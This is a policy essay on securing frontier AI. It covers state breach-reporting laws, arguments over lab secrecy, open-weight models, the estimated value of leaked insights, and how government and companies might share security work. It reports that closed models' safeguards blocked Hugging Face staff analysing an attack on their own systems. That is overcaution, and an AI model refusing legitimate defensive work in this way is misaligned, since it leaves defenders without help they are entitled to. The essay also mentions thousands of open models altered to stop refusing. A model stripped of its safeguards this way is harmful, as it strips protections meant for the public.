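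California's legislature found that voluntary reporting was inconsistent and that some developers didn't report enough. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, compared it in the Daily Herald with the safeguards that governments introduced for cars, electricity and air travel. The comparison arguably understates the need for reporting, because plane crashes are hard to hide, while the owner of a stolen file may be the only one who knows that a thief copied it.

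Critics worry that staff will spend their time on compliance instead of security. During an attack, a company needs its best engineers to remove the intruder, and explaining the incident to a lawyer distracts them. The states have kept this burden small by requiring only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company can correct the report later.

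The frameworks are more open to this criticism because a company can be penalised for failing to do what its framework promises, which gives it a reason to promise less. "We restrict access to weights" is easier to comply with than "two people must approve every request". Audits won't solve this problem if the auditor can only compare the company's conduct with a vague promise. A legal minimum would solve it, though it might become outdated or encourage companies to do no more than it requires.

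Breach reports can themselves become targets. An agency that collects accounts of security failures from every leading developer has something a foreign intelligence service would want, and exempting the reports from public records requests doesn't protect them from hackers. The agency should therefore collect less. A two-line statement that someone copied a model's weights on a certain date gives an attacker little help, and officials can ask for technical details by phone or read them at the company. Illinois does something similar with audits by letting the developer keep the unredacted report.

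The EU's requests are riskier in this respect because they cover how companies prevent theft. The replies could help a thief, so the Commission will have to protect them at least as well as the developers protect the originals.

Companies also complain about conflicting rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the New York law as another unique state standard, because its reporting deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, the White House has tried to discourage such laws with an executive order that threatens states with lawsuits and reduced broadband funding.

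The differences between the states are easy to manage. A company that reports to all of them within 72 hours meets every ordinary deadline and can send each much the same statement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three laws' definitions as nearly identical and notes that OpenAI supports them as the basis for a national standard. All three states also let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal reporting rule, if Congress or an agency creates one.

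A federal rule that copied the states' definition would simplify reporting, but it would still not require companies to report stolen weights before the theft led to death or injury. Removing the condition about death or injury would go too far, because a company would have to report every time an employee opened the wrong folder. Legislators could keep the condition for unauthorised access but drop it for exfiltration, so that a company would have to report as soon as it confirmed that someone had taken the weights.

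## How much secrecy and how much government involvement is justified

No law yet specifies how secretive an AI developer should be about its research or how much government help it should accept. Some people want defences that could stop the most capable states, which would need heavy government involvement. Others want companies to run their own security and reserve the strictest measures for the assets that need them. Advocates of openness think secrecy often makes AI less safe.

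### Protection against the most capable states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who warned board members about Chinese spying, published the book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. In its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, he expects companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most knowledge work as well as people, before 2030. He thinks AGI will decide military competition and that its secrets therefore deserve the same protection as the blueprints of a bomber or nuclear submarine.

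Aschenbrenner considers protecting algorithmic insights more urgent than protecting weights. He argues that stealing GPT-4's weights would have done China little good, but that researchers were already discovering the techniques for much stronger models.

Aschenbrenner wants data centres that have no internet connection and are guarded like military bases. Researchers would need security clearances and would work in the sealed rooms that intelligence agencies use, and the NSA would regularly try to break in. These measures closely resemble RAND's highest security levels. He argues that such security "will only be possible with government help", because companies can't threaten leakers with prison and don't know enough about how states attack. A security expert told him that even after a private crash programme, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority.

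Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements of how graphite absorbs neutrons. The next year Walther Bothe, a physicist in Germany, made the same measurement incorrectly and concluded that graphite was unsuitable for a reactor. Without Fermi's results to check against, the German project chose heavy water instead, which Aschenbrenner considers a decisive mistake.

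*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further and claims that Chinese agents have "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it publicly. The paper also cites growing calls for government involvement, including one from a commission that advises Congress on China, which proposed a "Manhattan Project" to build AGI.

Aschenbrenner also predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders still can't tell whether he was right. His case for extreme measures depends heavily on how soon AGI arrives and how much military power it brings. Kannegieter argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that the assumptions behind an early arrival needed more scrutiny. If AGI is decades away, the case for ordinary protection against spies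 remains, but it is harder to justify making researchers work like nuclear weapons designers.

### Security run by companies and graded by asset

Developers have generally preferred to choose their own measures. According to the Reuters report in The Indian Express, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps them come up with new ideas. AI research grew out of universities, where people discussed their work freely.

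Companies that hold this view still keep secrets. In 2025, OpenAI limited how many employees could see new algorithms and products and where they could discuss them, a practice it calls "information tenting". Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the company also installed fingerprint scanners and blocked unapproved internet connections. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, OpenAI's training sessions include a story about a spy who brings a child to a playground to befriend an employee.

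Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest useful questions for deciding which insights a company should protect, though they don't say which ones those are. Two of these questions are whether a technique works across many kinds of model, and how long it will stay valuable before something better replaces it or a rival discovers it independently. A company would be justified in strictly compartmentalising a training method that works on every model and might take rivals years to find, but not a trick for one type of chip that others will probably find within weeks.

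Aschenbrenner makes a strong argument against leaving this choice to companies. If security slows one developer by 10 per cent, that developer loses ground to its competitors, while the whole country benefits from the secrets the developer protects. Each company therefore has a reason to protect its secrets less than would be best for the country. A minimum security standard for all companies would reduce this problem, even if they still ran the controls themselves.

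He is less convincing when he says that research at 90 per cent of its normal speed is better than having every secret "instantly stolen", because security measures rarely stop every leak and most companies would keep some secrets without them. But he also points out that only dozens of people may need the full details of a breakthrough, and that trading firms keep valuable secrets that someone could give away in an hour's conversation. Both points support strict controls on a small number of insights, which a company could introduce without making its whole office a secure site.

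Thiergart takes a position between the two. In 2025 she aimed to give American developers the option of reaching SL5 within three years, without requiring them to use it. This is sensible, since a company may have only months to respond when a model becomes dangerous.

### Openness

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. In a letter quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models help outsiders find and repair weaknesses. Defenders also need models as capable as those attackers use. The signatories have commercial interests in this; Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run open models.

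Other advocates emphasise freedom. Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models make it harder for a government to control who can use AI and for what. Another argument is that secrecy is futile because ideas spread anyway. Employees change jobs, and rivals working on the same problem often find the same solution, so secrecy may delay competitors only briefly while keeping out researchers who would have found mistakes.

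The break-in at Hugging Face is good evidence for the argument about defence. When the company's staff tried to study the attack with leading closed models, the safeguards blocked their work as an attempted attack, so they used open-weight models instead. A closed developer could avoid this by giving trusted defenders special access, but the victim of an attack may not have time to apply.

The argument that openness helps people find flaws is weaker. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation says that people can fix the problems they can see. This works for ordinary software because most users want the repair, but someone who wants to misuse a model will keep the old copy. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it at least as likely that open weights make safeguards harder to develop. Anthropic sells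 closed models, so it has an interest too, but there is some evidence for his view. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions altered so that they no longer refuse requests.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel want to keep open models but set common standards for releasing them. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025, it tested how dangerous they could become by training them for malicious tasks, and concluded that they added little to the existing danger. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

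Few people who defend open weights want companies to publish everything else too.

### What a leak is worth

These positions depend partly on how much a thief gains. On the estimate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite for 2012 to 2023, the computing needed halves about every eight months, so an insight that doubles efficiency equals about eight months of algorithmic progress, and one that quadruples it equals sixteen. In general,

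months = 8 × log₂(improvement in efficiency)

where log₂ gives the number of doublings.

Developers also increase the computing they use for leading models roughly fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold gain each year, so the two together multiply effective computing by about 14 a year. Each insight is worth fewer months when measured against that faster pace.

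| Improvement in efficiency | Compared with algorithmic progress alone | Compared with algorithms and computing together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 8 months | About 3 months |
| 4 times | 16 months | About 6 months |
| 10 times | About 27 months | About 10 months |
| 100 times | About 53 months | About 21 months |

The last two rows match Aschenbrenner's estimate that the secrets American companies would discover before AGI could be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. The estimate covers many insights together and assumes that Chinese developers would not find equivalents themselves.

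All these figures assume that progress has continued at its pre-2024 rate, that the thief has the chips and engineers to use the insight, and that the insight works as well in the thief's system. They also assume that the thief didn't already know it. A stolen insight gives an advantage only until the thief would have learned it anyway. If a rival would have discovered the technique four months later, the theft puts it eight months ahead of where it would otherwise have been, but only for those four months, though it keeps whatever it built in that time.

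Epoch AI, a research institute, measured how far open models trail closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it calculated how long ago the best model of any kind had scored about the same as that day's best open model on Epoch's index of test results. The average gap was four months, or six months under a stricter rule that required the open model to have the higher score.

It is fairer to compare the four-month gap with the three months in the table's last column than with the eight months, because the gap reflects gains from more computing as well as better algorithms. A single insight that doubled efficiency could close most of the gap, and one that quadrupled it could more than close it. These estimates are very rough, because progress on Epoch's index also depends on other things, such as post-training.

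The gap also roughly limits the value of stolen weights. Someone who steals the best closed model on sale gains about four months over someone who downloads the best open one. The true figure is probably higher, since Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that companies sometimes hold back their strongest models. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the gap in hacking ability was six to seven months in October.

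Advocates of openness can take the short gap as a sign that secrecy achieves little. Aschenbrenner could reply that the gap is short because companies leak so much, and the copying campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI reported give him some support. Epoch's method measures the gap but not its causes, so it can't show which side is right.

The same units help to judge how much delay is worth accepting. If security slows a developer's algorithmic progress by 10 per cent, the developer loses 1.2 months of progress a year. Suppose it cares only about its lead, and the only danger is a leak that would give a rival an eight-month jump. The security measures are then worthwhile if they reduce the yearly chance of that leak by more than 15 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 8). If they slow progress by 30 per cent, the reduction must be more than 45 points. Few company-wide measures are likely to be that effective,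 but restricting access to one important insight slows far fewer people. On these numbers, grading security by asset is better than either sharing everything internally or restricting everyone.

This calculation leaves out physical harm. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may justify measures that would never pay for themselves commercially, particularly if no open model can do the same.

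### The costs of secrecy

**Mistakes survive longer.** Secrecy succeeded in Bothe's case, but it also let his error survive, because nobody who had the right figure could correct him. Strict compartments could have the same effect inside a single company. Developers can reduce the problem by showing confidential work to selected reviewers, but anyone can test an open model, including people the developer would not have chosen.

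**Employees may find it harder to speak out.** On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. In a letter, they argued that the abrupt dismissals could discourage others from raising safety concerns, according to CNA's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*. A company has to be able to enforce its rules. But outsiders can't judge these dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared, and that uncertainty may keep colleagues quiet.

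Government secrecy would put employees at greater risk, because anyone who revealed classified information could go to prison. RAND's framework partly answers this objection by including protected channels for whistleblowers from ISL2 upwards. Those channels are useful only if they lead to someone who can see the secret material and doesn't answer to the people the employee is complaining about.

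**Foreign staff come under suspicion.** Katrina Mulligan, who works on national security at OpenAI, said in April 2026 that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, and called for a faster route to citizenship for foreign employees. Infobae's *El arresto de un ingeniero de OpenAI reavivó temores* (2026) reports that after Abdulrahman Alfozan's arrest in October, the defence executive Palmer Luckey and the investor Shaun Maguire argued that the industry should focus on hiring citizens.

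A rule based on nationality can block access for people it doesn't cover. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

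Such a rule can also fail to cover the person it is meant to stop. US export law normally treats permanent residents like citizens, and Alfozan has been a permanent resident since 2020. Homeland Security Newswire recommends vetting people according to the risk of their particular role instead. This would still burden some foreign employees more than their colleagues. But the company would need to check only those who handle the most sensitive material, and it could also check citizens in the same jobs.

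**Secrecy gives a few people more power.** If only a handful of companies and security agencies know what the strongest models can do, few outsiders can object to how those organisations use them. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a weapon in a national contest makes that contest more likely. A Chinese official who reads that America is building a decisive weapon has a reason to spend more on spying and on a rival project.

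Aschenbrenner replies that theft would give the same power to dictators. He also thinks a lead of one or two years would give the United States time to make the technology safe, whereas a lead of one or two months would force it to rush. This is a serious argument, though it requires trusting whoever holds the lead to use the time for safety.

### Who should do what, and who pays

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, offers one way to divide the work between companies and government. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships include threat intelligence, joint attack tests, staff vetting and better protection for data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Under a separate order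 of 2 June, developers can choose to give the government certain new models up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

Aschenbrenner expects closer government involvement. In a 2024 podcast quoted in *Control Plane*, he predicted a joint venture between developers, cloud companies and the government, with intelligence agencies running security "at the very least".

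The table sets out who would most naturally pay and answer for failures under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Company's role | Government's role | Who pays | Who is accountable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company-run | Chooses and runs all controls | Sets legal duties and investigates crimes | The company and its customers | Executives and the board |
| Partnership | Runs the controls and decides who has access | Supplies intelligence, vetting and tests | The company for its controls, taxpayers for the agencies' work | The company for its controls, each agency for its advice |
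| Government-run site | Supplies researchers and models | Provides the site, guards it and clears staff | Mostly taxpayers | Officials, with oversight mostly behind closed doors |
| Open release | Tests the model and publishes it | May set standards for release | The company for testing, the public for any misuse | The developer, for its decision to release |

A government-run site would be far more expensive than the others. Intelligence agencies already have sealed rooms, but an AI project would also need its own servers with no outside connection, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Aschenbrenner wants the same isolation for the machines that run finished models. A company can't sell online access to a model from a data centre with no internet connection, so taxpayers might have to replace the lost revenue as well as pay for the building. That could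 be worthwhile for a model too dangerous to sell, but not for every model.

A partnership is cheaper and uses each side's strengths. The company knows its own code and can change it within hours, while the agencies know which spies are active and can check an applicant's past abroad. The agencies could test a model through the company's servers, so that there isn't another copy of the weights to steal.

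Companies may worry about what else the government will want. NSPM-11 also requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying only "lip service" to civil liberties. A developer that relies on an agency for vetting and intelligence may find it harder to refuse when that agency wants to use its technology in a way the developer considers wrong. Refusing would be easier if security help and purchasing were kept separate, with different officials in charge of each.

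Partnerships can also make it unclear who is responsible for a failure. If the NSA tests a system and misses a flaw, the company can blame the NSA, which can answer that the company built the system. A written agreement could require the company to repair every flaw it knows about and the agency to pass on warnings within a set time.

Vetting needs similar rules. An agency may reject an engineer because of intelligence it can't show to the company or the engineer, so someone independent must be able to review the decision. The agency would also hold files on the private lives of the people who know the most valuable secrets. Hackers have already stolen 22 million security-clearance files from the US government, a theft that Aschenbrenner himself cites as evidence of what states can do.
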